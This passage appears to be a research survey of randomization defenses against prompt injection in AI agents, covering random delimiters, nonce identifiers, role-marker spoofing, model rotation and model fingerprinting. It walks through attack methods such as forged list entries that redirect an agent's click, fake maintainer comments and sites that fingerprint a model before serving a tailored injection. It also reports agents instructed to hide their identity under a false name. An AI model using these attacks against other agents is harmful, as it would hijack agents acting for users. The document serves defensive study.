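Willison (2023) argued in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* that fixed markers are very easy to defeat. Hines (2024), at Microsoft, introduced "spotlighting", a family of techniques that help a model recognize untrusted text by enclosing it in markers, inserting a marker throughout it, or encoding it. Some companies now recommend random markers to developers. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises generating a new marker for every call to the model, making it too long to guess,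 and explaining in the instructions what it encloses.

This resembles SQLrand's form of instruction-set randomization, except that in SQLrand the database rejects any command without the secret number. In a prompt, only the model's reading of the text enforces the marker.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA). For each request, the agent's software picks a pair of markers at random from a list and puts the untrusted text between them. It also includes the markers in the instructions, which tell the model to ignore any commands between them. This takes 0.06 milliseconds and requires no change to the model.

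The researchers started with 100 pairs of markers, ranging from simple brackets to labeled rows of repeated symbols, and tested them against 20 strong attacks. They kept 20 pairs that stopped more than 80 percent of the attacks. A language model then generated variations on the best pairs over several rounds, producing a final list of 84. Attacks got past each of these at most 10 percent of the time, and 5 percent or less on average.

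Markers of ten or more ordinary keyboard characters worked best, especially if they included a word such as "begin". No emoji marker got the attack success rate below 10 percent. One random address is as good as another if the attacker cannot guess it, but a marker also has to look like a boundary to the model.

The main test used an agent that summarized text. Wang and colleagues collected 12 kinds of attack from earlier research and generated variations until they had 100 examples of each. They tried every example five times on each of four models, for a total of 6,000 attempts per model.

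| Model | Attack success rate | Most successful kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | Pretending the task is already complete, 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | Pretending the task is already complete, 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | Asking the model to play a role, 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | Asking the model to play a role, 33.4% |

These rates are low, but they do not show how much the randomness contributed, because the test did not compare PPA with an undefended agent or with one that always used the same good marker. Other details of the prompt can matter a lot. In a separate experiment on GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues kept the list of markers the same and changed only the wording of the instructions, and the success rate ranged from 21 to 95 percent.

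The main test used the best of those wordings, yet attacks on the same model succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent in the wording experiment. Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. The wording experiment may have used stronger attacks or weaker markers.

### A limit that more markers cannot lower

The attacks in the main test apparently did not try to guess the marker. Wang and colleagues used a formula to estimate the danger from an attacker who knows the whole list and guesses one pair from it:

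P = 1/n + ((n - 1)/n) × p

P is the attacker's total chance of success and n is the number of pairs. The formula assumes that a correct guess, which has a chance of 1/n, always works. The second term covers wrong guesses, where p is the chance that the attack still works.

With 84 pairs and p = 5 percent, the correct guesses contribute 1.2 percentage points and the wrong ones 4.9, for a total of about 6.1 percent. The table gives the results for other values.

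| Pairs of markers | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 84 | 6.1% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 1% | 0 |

The last column resembles ASLR, where a wrong address almost always fails, so each extra bit of entropy halves the attacker's chance. A list of 84 pairs has only 6.4 bits of entropy, which would be far too little for ASLR. But if p is 5 percent, replacing the list with an unlimited supply of markers only lowers the attacker's chance from 6.1 to 5 percent, because most successful attacks work without the correct marker.

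A failed injection is also less conspicuous than the crash that a wrong address usually causes, because the agent may finish its task as usual.

Wang and colleagues recognized that a defender needs both a large n and a small p, and bred their markers to reduce p. But p also depends on the model, the instructions and above all the attack, which an attacker can choose.

### Fresh markers for every request

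PPA's list is public, and a marker that leaks from one response may come up again in a later request. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) therefore replaces the list with a generator that makes a new pair of markers for each request. The generator hashes the time, a session number and a random string to give each marker 24 hexadecimal characters (96 bits), so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing it.

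They compared the two versions on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the original test. The most informative attack, which used deliberate misspellings and an urgent tone, succeeded in 88 of 100 tries against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against fresh markers. Another attack, which split its instructions into parts, succeeded in 26 of 30 tries against the fixed list and 4 of 30 against fresh markers.

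On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the misspelled attack succeeded 45 times with the fixed list and 38 times with fresh markers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Secrecy alone cannot explain the drop from 88 to 38 percent on Llama. The attack was fixed text that contained no guesses at the markers, and Dorzhiev and Liu found that no marker leaked in any of these runs. The attacker therefore knew nothing about the old markers that new ones could have made useless. Reusing a marker should not have mattered either, since each request was separate.

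In the formula, the new version must have reduced p. The most likely reason is how the markers looked. The old list contained 84 different designs, while the new markers all had the same long, regular form, which Llama may have treated as a clearer boundary. The researchers could have checked this by testing a single fixed marker of the new design. If that marker had also cut the success rate to 38 percent, the randomness would have contributed nothing against this attack.

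The 88 percent figure also shows how much p can rise, since the original 1,200 attacks succeeded only 8 percent of the time on average against the same model. If p is 88 percent, no number of markers can bring the attacker's chance of success below that.

Fresh markers do limit the damage from leaks. One attack that imitated boundary markers got the model to reveal the real ones in 14 of 30 tries with the old list and in none with fresh markers, although it did not take over the agent in either case. Another attack used a request to repeat the markers, and the model complied in all 30 tries with each version.

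A new marker makes that leak useless for the next request, much as TASR moves a program's code before accepting new input. But if a long task counts as one request and the agent keeps the same marker throughout, an attacker who learned the marker from an early reply could use it in a web page that the agent reads later. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest checking each response for markers before sending it.

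An attacker might not need to learn the marker. Rudd and colleagues attacked programs through pointers whose destinations they did not know. This was possible because a program has to be able to use its own pointers. Similarly, a model has to be able to read its own markers, and it also reads the attacker's text, which could refer to the marker without containing it. Dorzhiev and Liu did not test this kind of attack.

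### Random names for buttons and fields

Random strings can also protect the structure within data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that disguise untrusted data as trusted data instead of as instructions. The agent still does the user's task, but it acts on false information.

One of their attacks works on agents that browse the web. The agent's software converts each page to a numbered list of elements, which is easier for the model to read. Suppose a shop's "Buy Now" button is element 3. An attacker posts a product review containing a line that looks like another list entry, a "Read More" button also numbered 3. When a user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of that review by clicking element 3, and the software looks up the number and clicks "Buy Now".

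The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, all of which numbered elements in order. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

Choi and colleagues then tested this defense on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They replaced the numbers on web pages with six-character nonces, which are random strings made for one use. They also tested data in JSON, a common format in which each value has a named field, such as the sender or body of an email. They added the nonce to the end of each field's name and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending.

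The table gives the range of attack success rates across the six models.

| | Web pages | JSON data |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 33–100% | 31–43% |
| Nonces, attacker does not guess | 0% | 0–3% |
| Nonces, attacker guesses wrong | 0% | 0–1.5% |
| Nonces, attacker guesses right | 60–100% | 0–3% |

If each of the six characters is a lowercase letter or a digit, as in Choi and colleagues' example, there are about 2.2 billion possible nonces. That is 31 bits of entropy, slightly more than Linux gives a library's address.

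### Why a correct guess worked on web pages but not in JSON

The results for web pages closely resemble those for ASLR. The attack never worked without the secret and worked most of the time with it. For four of the six models, an attack with a correct guess succeeded more often than the same attack had against ordinary numbers. With Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the success rate rose from 33 to 73 percent. The models may have treated an unusual identifier as a sign that the entry was genuine.

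In JSON, the defense still worked in the correct-guess test, which in effect removes the secret, so something other than secrecy must have stopped those attacks. The instruction to check the names may have made the models pay more attention to the structure of the data. Choi and colleagues did not test that instruction separately, so its effect is unknown.

The two formats also differ in ways that probably matter. On a web page, the agent's software looks up the identifier in a table and requires an exact match, so an invented identifier selects no button and a correct one selects the attacker's target. In JSON, the nonce only marks a field as genuine, and the model has to check it.

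A forged record in JSON is also easier to distinguish from a real one. When a program puts text into a JSON field, it adds a backslash before each quotation mark to show that the mark is part of the text. Even with the right nonce, the attacker's record therefore contains backslashes that a genuine record would not. The web agents did not alter text this way, so a forged entry could be an exact copy of a real one.

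Random names were less effective when Choi and colleagues tested complete tasks. They ran a GPT-5.2 agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and other services. Random names reduced successful attacks from 53 of 108 (49.1 percent) to 31 (28.7 percent). The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell slightly, from 86.5 to 83.3 percent.

Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement. When the user asked for the total, the model included the false payment even though the payment's field names had the wrong nonce. The attacker only needed the model to count one more item, not to read a particular field. A conventional program that added up the payments would have ignored a record with the wrong field names.

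The defense also needs names to attach the nonces to. A web page's buttons have identifiers and JSON has field names, but much of what agents read is ordinary text. In another attack, Choi and colleagues posted a comment on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that included a fake second comment. The fake comment appeared to be from one of the project's maintainers and recommended a command. When a user asked for the maintainer's fix, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI all treated the fake comment as the maintainer's. If the agent receives such comments as plain text, they have no field names to randomize.

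### Names have meanings

ASLR can move a routine anywhere because the processor handles all addresses alike. But language models use the meaning of a name to identify what it refers to, so replacing it with a random string can make them less accurate. Choi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping the original name and adding the nonce to it. Accuracy on harmless JSON data still fell by about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other four models lost at most one point.

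Removing the meaning altogether can do much more damage. In *Semantics as a Shield*, Li and Shan (2025) tried to protect models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack inserted an instruction in each review telling the model to choose the wrong label. The defense gave the labels secret new names, which the model learned from a few examples, so that the attacker's instruction would refer to labels that no longer existed.

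Under attack, GPT-5 classified about 49 percent of reviews correctly when the examples used the original labels. Renaming the labels "green" and "red" raised this to 60 percent, but "i" and "j" lowered it to 20 percent and strings of punctuation lowered it to 2 percent. For this model, the names that are hardest to guess were therefore less accurate than the original labels. Names that fit the task worked better, but there are few of them and an attacker could try the obvious ones. GPT-4o was much less sensitive to the choice of names and classified at least 85 percent of reviews correctly with every set.

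### When a near match is enough

A parser is a program that divides text into parts according to fixed rules. Older injection attacks, such as those on databases, have to use the exact characters that the parser recognizes as boundaries. For example, a JSON parser that expects a quotation mark does not treat a dollar sign as a boundary. Language models are much less strict about which characters they treat as boundaries.

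Choi and colleagues measured this by changing the punctuation in their forged JSON records and giving them to GPT-5.2, without nonces.

| Punctuation in the forged record | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Quotation marks with backslashes | 41.8% |
| Single quotation marks | 42.6% |
| Curly quotation marks | 43.3% |
| Dollar signs instead of quotation marks | 38.8% |
| Parentheses instead of braces | 35.8% |

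The overall shape of the record mattered more than the exact characters. Across the six models, complete records succeeded 31 to 43 percent of the time, while fields that did not form a proper record succeeded 12 to 20 percent of the time. But with GPT-5.2 on web pages, exact copies always worked, while versions with the wrong punctuation worked 20 to 53 percent of the time.

It is hard to defend an agent by deleting dangerous characters, as many web applications do, because so many characters can serve as boundaries. The defender has to delete them all, including those the agent needs in file names and web addresses. In tests by Choi and colleagues, deleting them stopped most attacks but reduced accuracy on harmless web pages from at least 98 percent to between 67 and 81 percent.

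Chat models already have markers that an attacker should be unable to write. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers reserve some tokens to show where each message begins and ends. If someone types the name of a reserved token, properly configured software converts it to ordinary tokens. Software could identify the source of every message with certainty from the reserved tokens alone.

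Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* by putting imitation markers in a tool's output, followed by text that resembled a user's request. In simple tasks, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the false request more than 95 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 72.5 percent. In PPA's formula, the chance of a correct guess here is zero, but p is above 95 percent for most models.

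In AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 carried out harmful tasks 49.8 percent of the time when the user requested them and 47.8 percent of the time when an attacker imitated a user request in a tool's output. The attacker in this test could insert any characters into that output. When Edelman and colleagues restricted the attacker to properly formatted JSON, the imitation was still more than 80 percent as effective as a real request for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

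Random markers are harder for an attacker to imitate than reserved tokens, whose names are often public. A closer imitation tends to work better, but characters that look alike to a person may be quite different to a model. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that replacing the letters in forged markers with similar-looking characters from other alphabets cut the attack's success rate from 54.8 to 17.5 percent on Qwen-3 and from 51.4 to 0.3 percent on GPT-oss.

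Models also vary in how strictly they treat their markers. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four families of open models the same forged text, once with real reserved tokens and once with ordinary tokens. The ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points for three families, but by only 8 points for Qwen3-8B, because the model recognized in its reasoning that the text resembled a new message. With reasoning switched off, the difference grew to 50 points.

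A near match can also occur inside the model, which represents each token as a list of numbers. Zhan and colleagues searched for ordinary tokens whose numbers were close to those of a reserved token and found them in three of the four families. On Llama 3.1, using the nearest one restored the attack, and an attacker could type such a token without knowing any secret.

Edelman and colleagues trace the problem to training. In ordinary training conversations, the reserved tokens, the layout and the writing style all indicate the same speaker. A model can do well by relying on any of these, so training does little to teach it that only the reserved tokens count. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to disregard misleading style, it still accepted forgeries of its own markers, and training it against forged markers did not help with misleading style.

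Other researchers train the markers. *LTBD* (2026) learns four markers that separate instructions from data and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) assumes the attacker knows the prompt format and even the numbers that represent its protective tokens. Like the variants of Cox and colleagues, these defenses do not need a secret, but they lack the variants' logical guarantee that no single input can succeed.

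A defender can make checks stricter by moving them out of the model. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare defenses against prompt injection with W^X, which also tries to keep data from acting as instructions. A processor enforces W^X whatever the program does, while a model may follow an injected instruction despite its defenses. Pirch and colleagues recommend that software track where data came from and check each action before a tool carries it out.

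Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL, a strict system of this kind. It stopped all 108 of their data injection attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3 percent when it used random field names.

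## Can rotating models hide which one an agent runs?

A defender can also rotate models, picking one of several at random to read the untrusted text for each task or step, so an injection tuned to one model may reach another. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) reports that some providers already keep their model's identity secret, partly to reduce exposure to attacks tailored to it. Rotation is meant to make any identity an attacker discovers go out of date, as re-randomization does for memory addresses.

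Rotating models gives an attacker much less to guess than address randomization does. Choosing uniformly at random among 25 models gives 4.6 bits of entropy, and choosing between two gives one bit, while Linux randomizes a program's address with 28 or 29 bits. But even one bit can help if different models are vulnerable to different prompt injections.

### What rotation gains, and when it backfires

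Suppose an attacker has two injections, a and b, and the defender has two models, A and B. The table gives invented success rates.

| | Always model A | Always model B | Model A 39% of the time, otherwise B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a | 60% | 5% | 26% |
| Attack b | 5% | 40% | 26% |
| Best attack for whichever model is running | 60% | 40% | 48% |

A defender who uses only one model does best with B, against which attack b succeeds 40 percent of the time. Sometimes running A instead lowers the risk if the attacker can't tell which model is running. If the defender uses A with probability p, attack a succeeds with probability 0.05 + 0.55p and attack b with probability 0.40 - 0.35p. The two are equal when p is about 0.39, and both attacks then succeed about 26 percent of the time. An even split would be worse, because attack a would succeed 32.5 percent of the time.

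If the attacker identifies the model first, however, they use attack a against A and attack b against B, and succeed about 48 percent of the time (0.39 × 60 + 0.61 × 40). That is worse for the defender than using B alone. With these numbers, rotation stops helping the defender once the attacker identifies the model correctly about 82 percent of the time.

The attacker may not need to identify the model. If a web page can carry both injections without one interfering with the other, the attacker succeeds at least 48 percent of the time without knowing which model the visiting agent runs. Rotation also doesn't help against an injection that works equally well on every model.

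If one model is stronger than the others against every attack, rotation can only weaken the defense. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated jailbreak method that refines its prompts using the target's responses. With no added defense, it succeeded 98 percent of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 percent against GLM-5.2 and 19 percent against Kimi K3. If these rates held for an agent that rotated evenly among the three, attacks would succeed 49 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent against Kimi K3 alone. This was a single jailbreak method, so Kimi K3 may not be the strongest against prompt injection. But a defender would have to know how each model performs against many attacks before choosing a mix, and new attacks would change which mix is best.

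### Preference questions disguised as a website check

Fingerprinting uses a system's behavior to identify which model or software it is running. For an agent that rotates models, fingerprinting is the equivalent of an information leak.

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 8 percent of the answers gave the exact name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini all ten times.

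An earlier method, LLMmap, sends an application eight chosen queries and classifies the replies. It identified 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy. But it has to query the model directly and read the replies, and a website that an agent visits usually can't do either. Some of its queries also resemble prompt injections, so a safety filter may block them.

CAPTA gets around this by imitating a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to tell people from programs. An agent that requests something from a site, such as a weather forecast, must first answer multiple-choice questions that have no right answers. When asked to pick a color of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20.

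Whether a question can tell models apart depends on its wording and the options it offers. Four models all chose the lion as the most iconic animal of Africa, so that question didn't distinguish them. When asked simply to choose an African animal, one always picked the giraffe, one always picked the lion, and the other two usually picked the elephant and the zebra. Removing a popular option can also separate models. All four chose the same shape for a board game's tokens, but when Yan and colleagues removed that shape from the list, each model had a different favorite.

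Yan and colleagues automated the search for such questions. Language models proposed 275 questions, and the researchers kept the 30 for which different models had suggested the most varied answers. Another model then removed answer options in rounds, keeping a change if it made the models easier to tell apart. Finally, the researchers recorded how often each of the 25 models chose each option.

To identify which model an agent runs, the site calculates how likely each model would be to give the answers the site received. Suppose model A would give three answers with probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 percent, and model B would give them with probabilities of 10, 50 and 20 percent. If the answers are independent, A would give all three about 50 percent of the time and B only 1 percent, so A is about 50 times more likely to be the source.

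With ten questions, CAPTA identified the right model 99.0 percent of the time on average. Its accuracy was lowest for Grok-4.5, at 93.4 percent, mostly because it confused that model with Grok-4.6. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99 percent for every model.

Those tests questioned the models directly. Yan and colleagues also tested seven of the models inside four widely used agents, making 28 combinations. One visit with ten questions identified the model 94.1 percent of the time, and three visits raised this to 99.7 percent. When the check came as part of an installed weather service, none of the agents refused to answer or warned its user. When agents called the service directly, some asked the user for approval first.

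CAPTA was least accurate with Claude Sonnet 5 in the agent OpenClaw, identifying the model 67 percent of the time after one visit and 96.5 percent after three. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which Yan and colleagues think changed the model's preferences.

A defender might rotate in a model that the attacker has never tested. When CAPTA had records for 20 models and was also tested on five others, it labeled about 90 percent of the unfamiliar ones as unknown while still identifying about 95 percent of the familiar ones. But the new model doesn't stay unfamiliar for long, because the attacker can add it to the records for an estimated $4.50 to $17.

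### Clicks, pauses and writing style

A website can also identify which model a browsing agent runs without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up information on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the pauses between them, and a classifier learned to recognize each model from these records.

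Lugoloobi and colleagues scored the classifier by F1, which combines how many of a model's sessions it finds with how often it is right when it names that model. Scores ranged from 45 to 96 percent depending on the model, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. The strongest clues were how long a model waited before acting and how much those waits varied.

A harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the classifier on agents using a different harness from the one it was trained on, its scores fell nearly to chance. A defender could therefore vary the harness as well as the model, but the attacker could respond by collecting examples from each harness. A classifier trained on both harnesses scored between 74 and 81 percent.

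Writing style also reveals which model an agent runs. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles by having a defender try to identify the model behind an attacking agent. They built honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract attackers. Two of them required the agent to name its model and write some routine text, such as a note explaining a planned change, before it could get what looked like valuable credentials. A third asked only for the name.

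Agents often gave several names, many of them names of older models. Pasquini and colleagues ignored a list of common false names and took the first plausible name that remained, or, if none did, compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. On the two decoys that collected text, they identified the right model out of 15 between 90 and 92 percent of the time, even when the classifier had not seen the agent's task or harness before. Using writing style alone, they were right only 36 to 54 percent of the time.

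The researchers then told agents running six of the models to conceal their identity and give a particular false name. The agents gave that name in 92 percent of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent. The classifier still identified the right model from writing style 77 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent without the instruction. These agents all had the same task, and the classifier had already seen each model, harness and task, which probably explains why it was so much more accurate here than in the main test.

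An attacker therefore learns about a model mostly from its behavior, not from the name it gives. Harnesses also behave distinctively. Pasquini and colleagues told four apart in 92 percent of runs by observing how each masked passwords, ended slow commands and scheduled several actions at once.

### Identify the visitor, then choose the injection

A web page can fingerprint its visitor and show an injection only after identifying the model. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes websites that show agents different content from human visitors and tailor attacks to the model they detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that such a page is hard to catch, because anyone who inspects it with another model sees only the harmless version. A page that carried injections for every model would be much easier to notice.

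This resembles just-in-time code reuse, in which a script reads the victim's randomized code and then builds an attack to match. Neither attack requires knowing the random choice in advance. The web page attack is easier because the page can select a finished injection from a collection instead of assembling an attack from gadgets. But the attacker needs that collection and needs to know that each injection works better on its intended model than a general one would.

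There is little evidence for that last step. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and colleagues tested injections after identifying the model. Their results show that a website can often identify which model a visiting agent runs, but not how much that knowledge raises the attack success rate.

As with re-randomization, the effect of rotating models depends on timing. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, the browsing classifier's F1 score was 27 percent after ten recorded events, 56 percent after 50, and 72 percent after 100, close to the 75 percent it reached with complete sessions. If an agent changed models every ten events, this classifier would have little data for identifying each one. CAPTA is much faster because it can present ten questions in one visit.

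Suppose the defender in the earlier example picks a new model at every step. A page identifies the model as A at one step and shows attack a at the next. By then, the chance that the agent is running A is only 39 percent, so the attack succeeds 26 percent of the time, as it would if the attacker had learned nothing. TASR's re-randomization works on the same principle.

However, frequent rotation can give an attack more chances to succeed, because an agent normally keeps the text it has read in its conversation history, and every model that takes over reads that history again. If B ignores attack a, A may still follow it at a later step. Over five steps, A has a 91 percent chance of taking at least one turn. If A is as likely to follow the injection in the history as on a fresh page, attack a succeeds at least 55 percent of the time, more than double the 26 percent for a single step.

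Keeping one model for a whole task gives a website time to identify it, while changing models at every step exposes each of them to the same injection. Deleting or summarizing old pages would reduce that exposure, but the agent may need what was in them, and a summary can still contain the injection.

Researchers do not appear to have tested rotation within a session against either kind of attack. Yan and colleagues kept each combination of agent and model fixed, so their 99.7 percent figure depends on the same model answering on all three visits. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used one model per session. Li and colleagues state that they expect the model to stay the same while they question it, because providers usually take longer than that to update a service. Their method identified 80.6 percent of services correctly among 27 models, but a service that changed models between questions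 would give it inconsistent answers.

### Disguising a model

A defender who can't change models often enough might try to make them harder to recognize. Most disguises work well against a classifier that wasn't trained on them, but much less well once the attacker adapts.

Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, because their classifier identified models mainly by their pauses. Its scores fell sharply, but largely recovered after it was retrained on sessions with delays and used other patterns, such as where on the page each model tended to click. The researchers also told the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure. On one set of shopping tasks, this cut the classifier's score from 92 to 44 percent, but retraining raised it to 96 percent.

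Someone watching encrypted network traffic can also recognize a model without reading its text. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that adding extra instructions around each prompt reduced identification accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, reduced accuracy to between 75 and 89 percent. Random guessing would be 10 percent accurate.

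Another approach is to have a second model reword the first one's answers. Kurian, Holland and Oesch tested this in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) with nine small open models, choosing the second model at random each time. LLMmap identified the first model from its original answers 90 to 100 percent of the time, but from the reworded ones only 5 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the model. The reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals.

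This is a large reduction, but the researchers used the standard version of LLMmap, which had not been trained on reworded text. The experience with delays suggests that a retrained version would do better. Rewording also hides only the wording, so an agent that chooses blue on a CAPTA question still has to submit blue, and it still clicks in the same places.

A provider can also make one model imitate another's fingerprint instead of blurring its own. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, retrained a small part of a weak model so that it answered fingerprinting questions as a stronger one would. LLMmap misidentified the weak model as the strong one 76 to 95 percent of the time when both came from the same family, but at most 6 percent of the time when they came from different families.

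How well the disguise worked also depended on the test. The cross-family imitations passed as the imitated model more than 95 percent of the time against a classifier trained on ordinary conversations, but almost never against LLMmap. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the provider knew how the test worked and what sort of questions it used, which is realistic for a published test but less realistic for a website's private one.

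If an agent's model successfully imitated another, a website would choose an injection suited to the wrong model. But imitation works best within a model family, where models may also share weaknesses, so the injection could still work. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would, because they were studying fraud, in which a provider charges for a strong model while running a weak one that imitates it. Their weak models kept roughly their original scores on tests of ability, far below those of the models they imitated.

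### How can users tell which model served them?

Customers have good reason to check which model they are getting, because a user who chose a model for its resistance to prompt injection loses that protection if the provider quietly substitutes another. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama models found 11 whose answers differed from those of the reference version. Another study of 24 services from resellers could not confirm the advertised model in 45.8 percent of cases.

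Auditors use the same signals as attackers. Wang and colleagues' AgentProv gives a model 20 tasks that several tools could do equally well, such as adding an event to a calendar. It repeats each task 50 times and compares the model's tool choices with those of a trusted copy. The test costs less than a dollar and distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models.

AgentProv relies on tool choices because a provider's hidden instructions can change a model's wording without changing the model. In 15 tests in which only these instructions changed, comparing text led to ten false reports of a different model, while AgentProv made one.

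Wang and colleagues also simulated a provider that sent some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. This is the published test closest to model rotation, although here the provider switches models to cheat its customers. The table shows whether the audit detected the substitution.

| Share of requests served by the advertised model | GPT-4o advertised, rest served by GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 advertised, rest served by GPT-5.4 mini |
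|---|---|---|
| None | Detected | Detected |
| 30% | Detected | Detected |
| 40% | Detected | Missed |
| 50% | Missed | Missed |

A provider could therefore serve the cheaper model for about half of all requests and still pass. Testing with more samples would probably detect smaller shares but would cost more. The test can't distinguish a provider that rotates models for honest reasons from one that does so to save money. Either would fail if it advertised only one model and that model handled too few of the requests.

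If a provider honestly disclosed its mix of models, an auditor could compare the service with a reference that combines the same models in the same proportions. This would check the service's average behavior but would not tell a user which model had handled a particular request. It also would not help with methods that need to observe one model at length. For example, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, identify the model behind a coding agent by giving it six small programming tasks. In one, the first test run fails with a temporary error, to see whether the agent simply tries again or looks for a cause. The method was right 91 to 99 percent of the time among 24 models, depending on the harness, but it combines all six tasks into one fingerprint. The researchers treat services that mix models as a separate case and caution that behavior is evidence of which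 model is running, not proof.

Much of the conflict disappears if whoever runs the agent also rotates the models. A company that buys access to several models under their own names can choose among them, record each choice and audit each supplier separately, while websites see only the agent's behavior. The same applies to disguises such as random delays, which the company can add after the model responds.

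When a provider rotates models behind a single name, the customer has to rely on the provider's records to know which model replied. The provider could attach the model's identity to each reply and have the agent's software remove it before any website sees it, much as some diversified programs include their random seeds in crash reports. A dishonest provider could attach a false name, so the customer would need stronger evidence than the provider's word. Wang, Xie and colleagues mention TrustedARI, a system that uses cryptographic records to support claims about how a service handled a request. Such records could let a customer verify the model without relying on its fingerprint, so the defender could still disguise the fingerprint.

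## Does randomizing an agent's behavior stop attackers who can retry?

A defender who keeps a single model can still make an agent less predictable. Most agents can already give different answers to the same prompt, because a language model picks each word at random from the likely ones. A defender can also randomly change the input before the model reads it, for example by altering some characters. Or the agent's software can choose at random among policies, such as whether to ask the user to approve a payment.

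With any of these, an attack that worked once may fail the next time, but an attacker who can keep trying benefits because a failed attack may work on a later attempt.

### What another try costs

If an injection succeeds 2 percent of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 - 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

Suppose two agents each resist 98 percent of injections on average. The first always responds to the same text in the same way, so 2 percent of injections always work and the rest never do. The second responds randomly, so every injection works 2 percent of the time. An attacker who tries 100 different injections has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once against either agent. An attacker with only one injection gains nothing by repeating it against the first agent, but has the same 87 percent chance against the second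 after 100 tries. Randomness helps the defender only after the attacker has found an injection that works. If 10,000 copies of the agent then read that injection, the attacker takes over every copy of the first agent but only about 200 copies of the second.

Real attempts are not fully independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rates would have been 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. Some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts added successes mainly on the easier ones. Even so, an attacker with 100 attempts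 succeeded 13 times as often as an attacker with one.

A wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes the program, but an agent keeps running after it refuses a prompt. The attacker often loses almost nothing and may even learn from the refusal which words to change.

An attacker who chats directly with an agent can retry immediately. One who plants text on a web page sees less of what happens, but may be able to practice on a private copy of the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) models an attacker who submits content repeatedly and learns only whether each injection succeeded. The finished injection then has to work on agents doing different tasks for different users, but each visit to the page gives the attacker another try.

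Choosing policies at random can help an attacker who retries. Suppose injections succeed 0.5 percent of the time under a strict policy and 3.5 percent under a lenient one. Over 100 tries, an agent that always used the strict policy would have a 39 percent chance of falling to at least one attack. An agent that chose between the two with equal probability on each try would have an 87 percent chance, because about half the tries would be against the lenient policy.

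Random inspections are more useful, provided that detection has consequences for the attacker, because each retry then adds to the attacker's risk. If a company inspects a random 10 percent of the pages its agents read and bans the source of any injection it finds, an attacker has a 12 percent chance of making 20 attempts without a ban.

### Attacking the average

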